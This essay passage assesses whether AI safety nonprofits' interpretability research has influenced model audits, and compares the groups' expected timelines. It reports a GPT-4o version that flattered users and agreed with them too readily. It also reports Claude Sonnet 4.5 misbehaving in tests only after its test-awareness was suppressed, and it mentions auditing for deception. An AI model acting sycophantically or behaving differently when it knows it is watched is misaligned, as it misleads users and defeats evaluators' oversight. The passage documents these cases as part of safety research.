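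Potts's main example is the version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. As far as the public knows, OpenAI then looked for the causes without any formal interpretability method. It fixed the problem by changing the model's training and system prompt. Potts thought that if interpretability had played a meaningful role in this case, that would have been convincing evidence of its value for safety.

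Anthropic provided a better example the following month, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in tests only after researchers edited its activations to make it less aware of being tested. Using the model's internals therefore changed the audit's findings, but Anthropic still released the model.

That method doesn't appear to have depended on tools from any of the six nonprofits. Nonprofits have contributed to audits mainly in other ways. Anthropic used Transluce's Docent in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release, but Docent analyses transcripts, not model internals. Transluce's report on o3 was also about behaviour. Transluce's neuron descriptions had more than 12,000 downloads by late 2025, which shows that people wanted them but not that they changed anyone's decisions.

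At Apollo, too, people were already using the evaluations while the interpretability team was still developing a method. In his review, Segerie listed a small Apollo demonstration, which used only prompts, among the first important work on auditing for deception. He also wrote that Apollo was mostly famous for work other than interpretability.

These examples aren't a full survey. The long safety reports that AI companies published with many of their models in 2025 and 2026 may contain other cases in which model internals mattered, and companies may also use interpretability in decisions they don't describe publicly. But the known cases show that evaluators can use simple white-box methods and that nonprofits can influence audits. There is much less evidence that a nonprofit's interpretability research has influenced audits.

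Interpretability can also lead to worse decisions. Segerie's review quotes Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, on a policy memo that dismissed concerns about AI safety because mechanistic interpretability had supposedly been solved. In the Redwood conversation, Greenblatt worries that Anthropic's leaders have expected too much from the field and made worse plans as a result. If he is right, a group could produce accurate findings and still increase the risk, because people with power over AI overestimated what the findings proved.

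### Did the groups expect different amounts of time?

Redwood's choice of research fits a belief that powerful AI might come soon, since its leaders planned as if it had already arrived. Greenblatt also thinks mechanistic interpretability is very unlikely to solve most safety problems at its past rate of progress, especially if AI advances as quickly as many people at Anthropic expect.

But Timaeus took short timelines seriously too, so a belief that there was plenty of time doesn't explain why it stayed with interpretability. In early 2025, it said it had spread its research over projects that would produce results on a range of timelines, and that it would focus on techniques for current models and those coming soon.

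Its leaders instead hope to speed up the research. Hoogland says the team behind Resolution is investing heavily in AI systems that do research and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. The founders think theory makes this automation more useful because an AI system can suggest far more experiments than anyone can run, and a proof, or something close to one, can show which are worth pursuing.

The other groups are hard to compare because Apollo's launch plan, EleutherAI's post on alignment and Transluce's appeal for donations don't forecast when powerful AI will arrive. The groups' leaders may have had firm views, but these documents give no sign that the groups that stayed expected a longer wait than the ones that left.

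Expected timelines don't distinguish the approaches of two leading AI companies either. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped in April 2025 for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and wanted more work on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cited its own short timelines as a reason to look for useful results sooner. Both saw a need to hurry, but Amodei wanted the ambitious work to go faster, while Nanda's team chose a less ambitious goal.
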